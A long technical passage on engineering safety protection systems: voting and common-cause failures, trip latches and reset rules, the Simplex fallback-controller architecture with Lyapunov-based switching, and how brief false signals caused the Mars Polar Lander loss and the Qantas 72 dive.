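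These are averages over very different sites. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment, while others had many, so the average may not apply to a given plant. The figures also cover only dangerous faults that automatic checks had not found. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that spurious operation may need a separate β, because the shared causes can differ. A stuck actuator, for example, can prevent a valve from closing but can't make it close too early.

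Even with a modest β, shared failures cause most spurious trips. In the example with one-day repairs, a β of 10% for false votes raises the spurious trip rate from once in 6,000 years to about once in 100 years, and shared failures cause 99% of those trips. Faster repairs would make almost no difference, since all the channels fail together.

Channels can also agree on a wrong answer when none of them has failed. Lundteigen and Rausand give the examples of fire detectors that react to reflected sunlight or a welder's flame. Three identical detectors pointed at the same welder will all vote for a trip for as long as he works, so neither voting nor debouncing will filter out the false alarm. A detector that works on a different principle, such as heat or smoke, is more likely to disagree.

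The latest edition of the American standard for reactor safety systems, IEEE 603-2018, has a clause, absent from the 1991 edition, that requires designers to address any common-cause failure that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed adopting the 2018 edition in December 2025, in *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025). The rules it proposed to amend refer to the 1991 edition and, for many older plants, allow IEEE 279 instead. The proposal would make only the clause's opening requirement binding and leave designers some choice of method, because the NRC also accepts arguments based on the likelihood and consequences of a common-cause failure.

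### Latching the decision

A vote lasts only as long as the signals behind it, so protection systems latch their trips. The latch stores one bit, Q, which is 1 when the plant has tripped. The vote switches on its set input, S, and an operator switches on its reset input, R. If only one input is on, the result is obvious, and if neither is on, Q stays as it was. When both are on, the result depends on which input dominates:

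set-dominant: Q ← S or (Q and not R);

reset-dominant: Q ← (S or Q) and not R.

A trip latch should be set-dominant. With a reset-dominant latch, anyone who holds down or jams the reset button disables the protection. A latch whose stored bit means "running" should instead be reset-dominant, because the start button sets it and the stop button resets it. In both cases the stop command must override the other command. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, likewise gives stop controls priority over start controls.

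Even in a set-dominant latch, a jammed reset button can stop a trip from latching. R is then always on and the equation reduces to Q ← S, so the system still trips, but the trip ends as soon as the hazard signal clears. Designers avoid this by making the latch respond to a change in the button's state instead of its position. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, the current machinery standard requires the control system to monitor for such a change. The reset block in PLCnext, an industrial control platform, responds when the operator releases the button, so a button that stays down never resets the trip.

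Latching makes brief errors more serious, because a false signal lasting a tenth of a second can shut a plant for days. The risk of a false trip depends on whether the latch comes before or after the vote. Suppose each of three channels gives an average of one false signal a day, at random times, lasting 0.1 s. If the latch comes after the vote, the plant trips only when false signals from two channels overlap. The formula 6λ²r applies again, with the length of the signal in place of the repair time, and gives one spurious trip in about 400 years. If each channel latches its own vote first and nobody clears it, false signals from any two channels trip the plant even if they are hours apart, which happens within a day on average.

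Latching after the vote can miss a real but very short pressure pulse, because the pulse may reach the three sensors at slightly different times, so that no two votes overlap. As a compromise between the two arrangements, designers can hold each vote for a fraction of a second so that the votes overlap. A latch can also store a signal that arrived before it had any meaning, which is the most probable explanation for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999.

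### Finishing the protective action

The fallback often removes the signal that triggered it. If a relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel reaches 10 bar, it soon drops the pressure to 9.9 bar and the signal clears, although the vessel is still heating up. Without a latch, the valve would open and close repeatedly near the limit, like any other unlatched override.

Nuclear standards prevent this by treating the whole action as a unit. According to the NRC, IEEE 279 defined a protective function to include completing the protective action as well as starting it. IEEE 603 likewise requires a protective action to continue to completion once it has begun, and an operator must act deliberately to return the system to normal. The basic criteria of IEEE 279 remained unchanged in the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 (NRC, 1998). An NRC guide explains that, under IEEE 279, operators must also be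 able to start every protective action by hand at the level of the whole system. They can therefore add a trip that the automatic channels have missed, but they can't casually cancel one in progress.

The rule caused a dispute when IEEE members voted on the 1980 edition. Heil (1986) recounts in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* that some asked whether requiring a deliberate act to return to normal also prevented automatic controls from ending a system's operation. For example, an emergency pump may need to stop before its tank overflows, even if nobody has yet decided that the emergency is over. The subcommittee responsible for the standard clarified the wording. The difficulty arises because "finish the action" and "return to normal" sound like one event. A pump can switch off when its tank is full while the trip that started it stays latched and the reactor stays shut down.

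Engineers who favour latching give three reasons. First, a plant is usually safe when it is shut down. According to *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, shutdown is the desired response to an upset in most processes, and designers usually make a loss of power or the failure of certain components cause a shutdown too. Holding the trip therefore prolongs the loss of production but adds little danger. Second, the cause of a trip is often unknown at first and may remain after the signal clears. For example, a pipe may stop leaking because the pump has stopped, then leak again when the pump restarts. Third, a plant that restarts by itself may trip again for the same reason, and each cycle strains the equipment.

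### Resetting without restarting

A machine may have stopped because a person is inside it. Opening the gate of a robot cell stops the robot, but if a worker walks in and the gate swings shut behind him, the gate sensor returns to its normal reading even though the hazard is now greater than before.

The machinery standard, ISO 13849-1, therefore separates resetting from starting. *Manual reset function*, a forum page that reproduces the clause from an earlier edition, states that the stop must remain in force until conditions are safe for a restart. Where the risk assessment calls for it, a person must then confirm this by a separate, deliberate action. The reset is possible only if all the safeguards are working, and it must not start any movement itself. It only allows the control system to accept a separate start command, so a single accidental press can't set the robot moving.

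The reset button has to be outside the danger zone, where the operator can see that nobody is inside. If part of the zone is out of sight, a second button can be installed inside the zone. After checking the hidden area, the worker presses the inner button, walks out, and presses the outer one within a limited time, so the system can't be reset unless someone has gone inside.

The fourth edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023) is now in force, and European standards bodies had to withdraw conflicting national versions by May 2026. The reset clause moved from 5.2.2 to 5.2.2.3, according to a comparison table by IBF, a machinery-safety software company. DGUV says designers must now specify the conditions that permit a restart for every safety function. They must also reduce workers' motivation to defeat the safeguards, which workers may well do if every false stop means a long walk to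 the reset button.

The European Union's regulation has a similar rule for emergency stops. The stop command stays in force until someone specifically releases the device, and releasing it only permits a restart. The rule is less strict for automatic machinery, which may restart after a stoppage without intervention as long as this does not create a hazardous situation. The designer of such a machine has to show that the automatic check is as good as the person it replaces.

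### When a trip is itself a hazard

The case for latching is weaker when stopping is dangerous, and even a plant that can stop safely runs some risk in doing so. In their peer-reviewed article *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) list lost production, stress on components and systems, and hazards while operators restore the system as consequences of spurious activation. Their lecture material adds that repeated false alarms can make people lose confidence in the protection. They also point out that a false activation can create a hazard directly. For example, an airbag may inflate during normal driving, or a valve may close by mistake on the outlet of a vessel that separates oil, gas and water. These examples come without accident counts, so they don't establish how often spurious trips do harm.

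Industry sources classify spurious activations differently. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, IEC 61508 counts them as "safe failures", on the assumption that they put the equipment into a safe state. OREDA, the oil and gas industry's reliability database, counts them as critical failures because they interrupt production. IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, requires designers to estimate the spurious trip rate and consider it when they choose a design, but gives no method for weighing it against safety. An analyst who accepts the label "safe failure" will count a false airbag inflation as safe and may miss the danger it creates.

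Moving from two-of-three to one-of-two voting reduces the chance of a missed trip by 0.02 percentage points and increases the chance of a spurious one by 1.96 points. The increase is 99 times the reduction, or (1 − p)/p when both of each channel's error rates equal p. If a real hazard is present at one in every 1,000 decisions, one-of-two voting is better only if a missed trip does about 99,000 times as much harm as a spurious one. That may be true where a missed trip causes an explosion and a spurious one loses an hour of production, but it can't be true of an aircraft's flight controls if a false override is as likely to crash the aircraft as a missed one.

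An aircraft in flight has no safe stopped state. Shutting down its engines starts a descent, and locking its control surfaces may do worse. A latch that holds the fallback until someone on the ground has found the cause is useless because the aircraft has to keep flying in the meantime. A walking robot may fall if its motors lose power, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway replaces one hazard with another. Even for industrial machinery, the European Union's regulation does not require an emergency stop where it would not reduce the risk, and any such stop must not create additional risks. The regulation also requires that a machine not drop the piece it is holding if it loses power.

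The difference is partly one of degree. A reactor can stop its chain reaction in seconds, but its fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling. The NRC quotes a definition from IEEE 603-2018 that includes the ability to reach a safe shutdown condition and maintain it, and the standard lists heat removal after an accident among the safety functions. A reactor that has shut down therefore still depends on other equipment to keep it in that state. An aircraft's fallback has to do far more, because it must steer the aircraft continuously and leave it somewhere from which a pilot or the primary controller can take over again.

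## Simplex: switching to a fallback controller and back, 1990s onward

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex, a design in which the fallback keeps the system running instead of shutting it down. They wanted it mainly for software upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a better process that needed only small changes to the control software. The factory never adopted the new process because the last attempt to modify that software had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

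Voting doesn't solve this problem. If engineers upgrade one of three voting computers, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. They avoided it by letting redundant components give different outputs, as long as each one meets the system's basic requirements. For example, an oxygen mask is much less comfortable than a pressurised cabin, but either will keep a passenger alive.

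### Two controllers and a decision module

In Simplex, the primary controller is called the advanced controller, the fallback is called the baseline controller, and the runtime monitor is called the decision module. Engineers verify the baseline controller and the decision module, but not the advanced controller. *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a process for coating surfaces with thin films.

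Simplex is useful beyond upgrades. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine any two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the example of sorting a list. A fast but unverified program sorts the list, and a small verified program checks that the result is in order and no items are missing. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead.

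A control command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. Sha's monitor checks where the command would take the system. If the fallback could still keep the system stable from there, the monitor allows the command, even if it looks odd. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older control laws can handle.

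### Why switching in time keeps the system safe

The monitor needs a quick way to tell whether the fallback can still cope. One way is to find a function V that gives each state of the system a number, with these properties:

- V is zero at the state the fallback steers towards, and positive everywhere else;
- V never rises while the fallback is in control;
- every state with V ≤ c is safe.

Engineers call V a Lyapunov function, and c is its safe level. For a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, V can be the ball's energy, which falls until the ball rests at the bottom. If the energy is too low for the ball to reach the rim, the ball can't leave the bowl.

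The safety proof takes four steps:

1. The system starts with V ≤ c.
2. The monitor lets the primary controller continue only if V is certain to stay at or below c until the fallback could next take over.
3. Otherwise the fallback takes over while V is still at or below c. Since V can't rise under the fallback, it stays there.
4. Every state with V ≤ c is safe, so the system never becomes unsafe.

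None of these steps depends on how the primary controller chooses its commands.

Every state with V ≤ c is recoverable, but the recoverable region is often larger. For the robot vehicle, whose fallback is to brake, the stopping-distance formula gives the whole region. If the system's dynamics and limits are linear, software can compute a fallback and a switching rule together by solving a standard optimisation problem. There is no such direct method for nonlinear systems. Yang, Islam and colleagues used barrier certificates, which are related to Lyapunov functions, to find recoverable regions for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden changes of mode. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) extends the method to systems whose dynamics engineers know only approximately. Its main application is a small electricity grid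 in which a neural network controls the voltage.

### What the proof assumes

The second step of the proof is the hardest, because the monitor checks only at intervals. Suppose the safe level is c = 1.2, the monitor checks ten times a second, and no command can raise V by more than 2 per second. Between checks V can rise by 0.2, so the monitor has to switch when V reaches 1. If the calculated value of V can also be wrong by up to 0.1, the monitor has to switch when that value reaches 0.9.

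*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, includes this delay in general proof rules and verifies them with a computer proof assistant. In one example, an unverified controller flies a drone inside a circular area, and a fallback controller turns it back if it leaves. The drone must not fly beyond a ring surrounding this area, so the ring must be at least as wide as the distance the drone can fly between checks plus the full width of its turn. At 20 m/s, with a check every half-second and a turning radius of 40 m, the ring must be at least 90 m wide.

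The proof also depends on the model of the physical system. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system responds, so the original design may no longer work. If an aircraft's control surface jams, for example, V may rise under the fallback. Engineers also have to assume a limit on disturbances such as gusts, and make sure that V still falls at the edge of the safe region when disturbances reach that limit.

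A fault in the primary controller must not disable or delay the monitor or the fallback. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) proposes running the learned components and the safety-critical functions in separate domains on a single chip. A hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating systems, keeps the domains apart.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the fallback may take a long time to bring the system back, because the proof requires only that V never rises. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing fallback design methods for ignoring real-time deadlines for correcting the system's course.

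### Giving control back

Phan, Grosu and colleagues write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in traditional Simplex, the fallback stays in control forever once it has taken over. Having no automatic switch back suits a factory testing new software, where engineers can fix the bug before trying again, but a delivery drone would not finish its trip if the fallback took over on the way.

Switching back to the primary controller is safe if it happens only in states where the monitor would have let that controller continue. Slagel and colleagues make this a condition of their proof rule for switching back. They have another rule for proving that the fallback can reach such a state, but it doesn't guarantee that the fallback will.

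Control can switch back and forth rapidly if the fallback takes over when V reaches 1 and gives control back as soon as V drops below 1. Suppose the primary controller keeps raising V by 2 per second, while the fallback makes V decay as exp(−t), with t in seconds. The primary controller then pushes V from just under 1 to almost 1.2 in a tenth of a second, and the fallback needs about two tenths to bring it back, so control switches about six times a second.

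This happened in a simulation of two connected water tanks by Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*. One of their primary controllers kept the inflow valve open at a constant setting. Once the tanks were nearly full, the fallback had to keep closing the valve to prevent an overflow, and control switched rapidly back and forth. The safety proof still holds, because it doesn't depend on how often control switches. But very fast switching causes wear and jerky motion, and it can excite vibrations that the model leaves out, which would weaken the proof.

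The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for leaving and returning. Suppose the fallback takes over at V = 1 and gives control back at V = 0.25. The time it needs is given by

exp(−t) = 0.25, so t = ln 4 ≈ 1.4 s.

If V had already reached 1.2 when the fallback took over, control would return to the primary controller after about 1.6 s. A primary controller that still drives V toward the limit needs nearly 0.4 s to raise it from 0.25 to 1. The whole cycle therefore now takes about 1.8 s instead of 0.3 s, but the primary controller has control for only about a fifth of the time, down from a third.

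A return threshold can also be too low. If a steady wind adds 0.2 per second to V, the fallback can't bring V below 0.2 and takes 2.8 s to bring it from 1 to 0.25. If the wind adds 0.3 per second, V never reaches 0.25 and control never returns, although the system is safe.

A dwell time is the minimum time a controller stays in control after each switch. A dwell time of 2 s for the fallback limits overrides to one every 2 s, whatever the readings are. Giving the primary controller a dwell time as well would be dangerous. If the monitor had to leave it in control for half a second after each return, V could rise from 0.25 to 1.25 and pass the safe level before the monitor was allowed to act.

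Neither remedy helps if the primary controller makes the same mistake every time it regains control. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain the primary controller, a neural network, while the fallback is in charge. The network keeps proposing commands, which the system does not carry out. They simulate each command and penalise the network for any that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. The network regains control either when a simulation shows that it would not trigger another override for a set number of steps, or when the system is far enough from the switching boundary. They report that the exact number of steps or distance made little difference.

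They compared two ways of training such a network on an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must keep upright. In the first, a filter replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one from the fallback, and the network learned from the replacement. In the second, the network learned from its own bad command and a penalty. After a million training steps, they ran each network without a filter from the same 1,000 random starting positions. With two learning algorithms, the networks trained on replacements gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. The penalised networks gave none in runs of 500 steps. A network that has learned only from corrected commands may therefore need the override indefinitely. However, the experiment tested initial training on one simple system, so it doesn't show how well retraining between overrides works.

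### What one false reading does

Hysteresis prevents rapid switching because the true value of V can't jump from 0.25 to 1, but a false reading can make the measured value jump that far. The table shows how a single false reading lasting 0.1 s affects the logic above, with and without a 2 s dwell time for the fallback.

| False reading | True situation | No dwell time | Dwell time of 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
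| Too high | Primary in control, V = 0.2 | Fallback runs for 0.1 s | Fallback runs for 2 s |
| Too high | Primary in control, V = 0.6 | Fallback runs for 0.9 s | Fallback runs for 2 s |
| Too low | Fallback took over 0.1 s ago at V = 1.2 | Primary regains control; V can reach 1.29 | No effect |
| Too low | Primary in control, V rising past 1 | V can reach 1.4 | V can reach 1.4 |

If a brief false reading triggers the fallback while V is actually 0.6, a single threshold at 1 would return control at the next reading. With hysteresis, the fallback must first bring V down to 0.25, which makes the override about nine times as long. The dwell time extends it further. In traditional Simplex, the same false reading would remove the primary controller permanently.

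A reading that is too low is more serious, because V can then pass the safe level of 1.2, beyond which the proof doesn't apply. The dwell time prevents this just after an override. By the end of the dwell time, V has fallen to 0.16 or less, so returning control is safe whatever the next reading is. But the dwell time doesn't help if a false reading delays the override. To allow for one missed check, the monitor would have to switch at 0.8 instead of 1.

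Debouncing the override has a similar drawback. If the monitor waits for three high readings in a row, V can rise by 0.6 before it acts, so it has to start counting at 0.6. This leaves the primary controller much less room to operate, and the fallback takes over more often for harmless reasons. Waiting for three low readings before returning control adds only 0.2 s of fallback time and uses none of the safety margin, so the monitor can be slow to return control even though it has to override quickly.

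### Proving more of the region while the system runs

A region that engineers prove safe in advance is usually smaller than the true recoverable region, which leads to needless overrides. Johnson, Bak and colleagues (2016), in *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design*, reduced this problem by doing part of the proof during operation. Their monitor combines results prepared offline with a reachability computation, which finds a set containing every state the system could reach. On an inverted pendulum with limited motor force, this more than doubled the region they could verify. They also ran the computation on ARM processors and small AVR microcontrollers to show it doesn't need a powerful computer.

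Maderbacher and colleagues' software stores the results of such proofs so that the monitor doesn't have to repeat them. It first computes a recoverable region from models of the system and the fallback, and derives the switching rule from that region. When a command from the primary controller would take the system out of the region, the software tries to prove that the fallback could recover from the new state too. If it succeeds, it permanently adds that state and its surroundings to the region. If it fails, it looks for a short sequence of commands that would bring the system back, and adds any it finds to the fallback as a patch.

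In the simplest example, a number x has to stay between −3 and 8. The initial region runs from −1 to 2. When the primary controller tries to reach 4, a successful proof extends the region to 4. At 6, the original fallback would have continued past 8, so the software adds a patch that steers down instead. After another patch, the primary controller can go up to 8.

They also simulated a racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The fallback steered to the middle of the track and stopped. The first lap required many new proofs, but later laps needed about 40 each. Making the area added by each proof four times as wide reduced the number of successful proofs over 15,000 control cycles from 2,945 to 803, but increased overrides from 123 to 268 because more of the attempted proofs failed.

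Checking a command against the stored region took about 10 milliseconds, and proving a new state safe took up to a second. A second is a long time at racing speed, so a real car might have to use the fallback while the proof runs and benefit from the result only on the next lap. Patching was far slower, taking 4 hours of computing for ten laps at Spielberg and 18 at Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing it in a simulator beforehand. Their car could change speed instantly, which makes stopping much easier than in a real one.

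### Checking and storing a backup plan

All the designs so far need a fallback that engineers or software have verified. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement. Its monitor always stores a plan that it has already found to be safe. At each step, the primary controller proposes a command, and the fallback adds further commands that should bring the system to safety, for example by parking a car at the roadside. The monitor checks the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, it replaces the stored plan, and the system carries out its first command, the one the primary controller proposed. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the stored plan.

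The proof is that the system starts with a safe plan and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so there is always one to follow. A bad fallback can therefore cause more interruptions but not an accident. For the proof to hold, each plan has to stay safe forever, including after its last command. For example, a drone's plan can end with a landing, and a plan for a group of aircraft can end with them on courses that move steadily apart.

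Control returns to the primary controller as soon as a new plan passes the check, with no hysteresis or dwell time. In one simulation, 12 robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The monitor rejected the proposed plan 10 times, but every robot arrived, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7.

In a second simulation, F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones and adapted from two aircraft to many. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. When the monitor was added, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the monitor allowed them within 1,600 feet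 and so changed their courses much less. With 15 aircraft, the smallest separation under the monitor was 1,500.5 feet.

A margin of half a foot is meaningful only if the simulation is exact, and here the monitor predicted the flights with the same model that produced them. Computing time may also be a problem. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so it would simulate 15 aircraft only about 4 times faster than real time. Checking a one-minute plan would then take around 16 seconds, but the aircraft chose new commands every 2 seconds. A faster computer or several processors could solve this. A late check is not dangerous in itself, because the aircraft continue on the stored plan.

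For the robots, Mehmood and colleagues also tested a check that allows for sensor errors. It computes every position each robot could reach if its measured position and velocity are slightly wrong, and accepts a plan only if all those positions are safe. For seven robots, the check took about 1.5 of the 300 milliseconds between commands.

This protects against errors up to a fixed size, but not against a completely wrong reading. If such a reading makes a safe plan look dangerous, the system follows its stored plan for one step and can return to the primary controller at the next. But if it makes a dangerous plan look safe, the monitor accepts that plan and discards the stored one, which would have worked.

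## Brief signals that defeated flight software: 1999, 2008 and 2016

In 1999 a Mars lander probably shut down its engines 40 metres above the ground. In 2008 an airliner pitched down in cruise and injured more than a hundred people, and in 2016 another Mars lander released its parachute too early, more than 3.7 km above the ground. Each incident began with a brief signal, although all three vehicles had some protection against bad readings. The official inquiries describe the software in enough detail to trace how it handled successive readings.

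### Mars Polar Lander: a signal kept for a minute

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as it was about to enter the Martian atmosphere, and never heard from it again. The lander sent no data during its descent, so *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, a review by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had to rely on the design, the software and tests on the ground.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that switched on when the foot met the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, because their thrust could otherwise tip the lander over. The software therefore stopped them as soon as the sensor on any one leg indicated contact. This one-of-three vote made the software less likely to miss a touchdown but more likely to register a false one. To guard against stray signals, the software required two contact readings in a row from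 the same leg, 10 milliseconds apart.

The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. Tests had shown that this movement could switch the sensors on for a moment. The software was supposed to make no use of the sensors until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres. It started reading them much earlier, however, because sudden changes in processor load had caused problems on other missions and the designers wanted to keep the load constant. The false signal then had the following effect:

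1. A leg unfolded and its sensor gave two contact readings in a row. The software set that leg's touchdown indicator to "true".
2. The leg stopped shaking and the sensor returned to normal, but no instruction set the indicator back to "false".
3. About a minute later, the radar measured 40 metres. The software checked whether any sensor was reporting contact at that moment, which would have meant that it was faulty. None was, so all three passed.
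4. The software enabled engine shutdown, found a healthy sensor whose indicator was "true", and stopped the engines.

The lander was descending at about 13 m/s at that point. Falling the remaining 40 metres in Martian gravity would have brought it to

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 m/s,

or about 80 km/h, which was enough to destroy it.

The check in step 3 protected the lander from a sensor that was stuck on, but not from one that had been on briefly. Before launch, engineers had tested the software with one sensor stuck on. The software ignored that sensor and landed correctly using the other two, which gave the engineers some confidence in the design. They did not test a sensor that switched on and then off again.

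A longer confirmation time would have been a poor solution. The false signals in leg tests typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, one under 10 milliseconds never does, and one in between may, depending on the timing. A 33-millisecond signal can cover four readings, so the software would have had to require five in a row to ignore it. After a real touchdown, five readings take 40 to 50 milliseconds, which would have left almost no time to stop the engines.

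Requiring two of the three legs to agree would not have solved the problem either, because all three unfolded at about the same time. Engineers later tested the legs of a sister lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a cold vacuum chamber. The false signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second, so each test produced at least one that was certain to stop the engines. Averaged over the six signals and all possible timings, the chance of two contact readings is about 50% per leg. If the legs behave independently, at least one of the three sets its indicator 88% of the time, and at least two do so 50% of the time. Six signals are too few for a reliable estimate, but the risk with two-of-three voting would clearly have been large.

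Engineers fixed the fault by adding one line of code to the 2001 lander's software. The line sets the indicator to "false" in every cycle, just before the software examines the latest two readings, so the result depends only on those readings. The original indicator had worked as a latch, so it still held a signal from a minute earlier, when touchdown was impossible.

Engineers had several chances to find the error before launch. The system requirements said that the software must not use the sensor data above 12 metres, a limit later raised to 40. That rule was missing from the software requirements, so nobody tested for it. A leg test on 16 June 1997 revealed the false signals, but engineers did not consider them when they reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later. The engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the code reviews.

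The best chance to catch the software error came on 4 June 1998, when a team unfolded the legs of the actual spacecraft with the touchdown software running. The software detected nothing, even when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, because a mistake in a wiring drawing had led to the sensors being connected incorrectly. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads again, and the software detected a touchdown. But they did not unfold the legs again. According to JPL, doing so might have exposed the software error.

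An engineer found the flaw by accident while testing the 2001 lander. He pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, noticed his mistake and let go. He was surprised when the software later stopped the engines before the simulated landing.

The software error is certain, but no telemetry confirms that it caused the loss. This explanation fits the code and the leg tests, and JPL considered it likely if the lander was still working when it reached that stage. JPL's review also found potentially catastrophic weaknesses elsewhere, including in the temperature control of the descent engines, so something else could have destroyed the lander first. It recommended testing such logic with transient and spurious signals, and repeating any important test that a configuration error had spoiled.

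### Qantas 72: one reading accepted without a check

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, and 12 people were seriously hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), that the flight control computers had commanded the dive because of false angle-of-attack readings.

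The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. The A330's computers therefore lower the nose when the angle is too high, whatever the pilot commands. The pilot is the primary controller here, and the computers provide both the runtime monitor and the fallback.

Three separate units supply the readings. Two minutes before the dive, unit 1 started to mix up its data, probably by attaching one measurement's label to another's value. Its angle-of-attack readings were mostly correct but occasionally jumped to false values such as 50.6°, which the unit marked as valid.

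For most measurements, the A330 used the median of the three units, which a single false value can't change much. Angle of attack was an exception because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, the two on the right could both be wrong in the same way and outvote the one on the left. The computers therefore used the average of readings 1 and 2, with these safeguards:

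- They compared all three readings every 40 milliseconds. If one unit differed too much from the median for more than 1 second, they rejected its air data for the rest of the flight.
- They limited how fast the average could change.
- If reading 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the current average of readings 1 and 2 for one sample, without limiting the change or checking for a spike. After that, the normal rules applied again.

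The A330's rules worked for a single spike, which ended before the computers checked the readings again. They also worked for a lasting error, because the computers rejected the faulty unit after 1 second and had two good ones left when the hold ended. But the rules failed if unit 1 gave a short spike, recovered, and was giving another spike when the hold ended, because neither spike lasted long enough for the computers to reject the unit. The original flight software of the Boeing 737 MAX did not compare sensors in this way and acted on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time.

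Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulator with the following sequence.

| Time since the first spike began | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Value used for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 to 1.2 s | Spike, normal, then second spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |
| After 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

The 26° is the average, (50.6 + 2.3)/2 = 26.45. It triggered two corrections. The stall protection moved the elevator, the tail surface that raises or lowers the nose, by 4°. A second function, which counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6°. Together they produced the 10° nose-down movement on the flight recorder.

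The limit on the rate of change, meant to keep out sudden false increases, then made things worse by slowing the return to the correct value once the false one was in. The value stayed high enough to keep the corrections active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's sidestick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. A spike of more than 57.7° would have done less harm. With reading 2 at 2.3°, it would have pushed the angle the computers were using above 30°, where they switch off the stall protection.

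Redundant computers did not prevent the dive. The A330 has three primary flight control computers, each with two channels that check each other's calculations. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but both worked from the same specification, so both channels contained the same gap. The channels read the data at slightly different times, so the false value started and ended at different moments in each. They reported a fault, but only after the dive had started. A second dive followed less than three minutes after the first. More fault reports then led the computers to switch off the stall protection. This limited the second elevator movement to about 6°.

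### Where the 1.2 seconds came from

Airbus copied the A330's first version of these rules from the smaller A320, and that version had no 1.2-second hold. During a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was correct. Airbus then redesigned the rules and added the hold.

The designers chose 1.2 seconds because they considered it the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value during rapid manoeuvres. They therefore made the computers take a current value when each hold ended, before another could begin. This was a sensible way to avoid flying on old data, but the computers could have checked the current value too. In the conditions of the Qantas flight, the median of the three readings would have been close to 2.3° and just as recent as the average.

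The safety assessment considered a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. Airbus classified it as "hazardous", the second most serious of four levels. But the assessment found that a false reading could cause it only if two units were wrong at the same time. Airbus calculated the probability of that as less than one in a billion per flight hour, and assumed that the computers could cope with any failure of a single unit.

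That assumption partly reflected what the engineers had seen. They knew spikes occurred on many flights, but had never seen more than a few on the same flight. The manufacturer of the units had not listed repeated spikes among the possible failures. As with the range sensor's bursts of errors, the danger depends on how the errors are spaced. Suppose each spike lasts half a second. If a sensor produces one isolated spike per 100 hours, the chance that another is present 1.2 seconds after the first began is about 1 in 720,000. If a failing unit produces a spike every 5 seconds on average, the chance is about 1 in 10.

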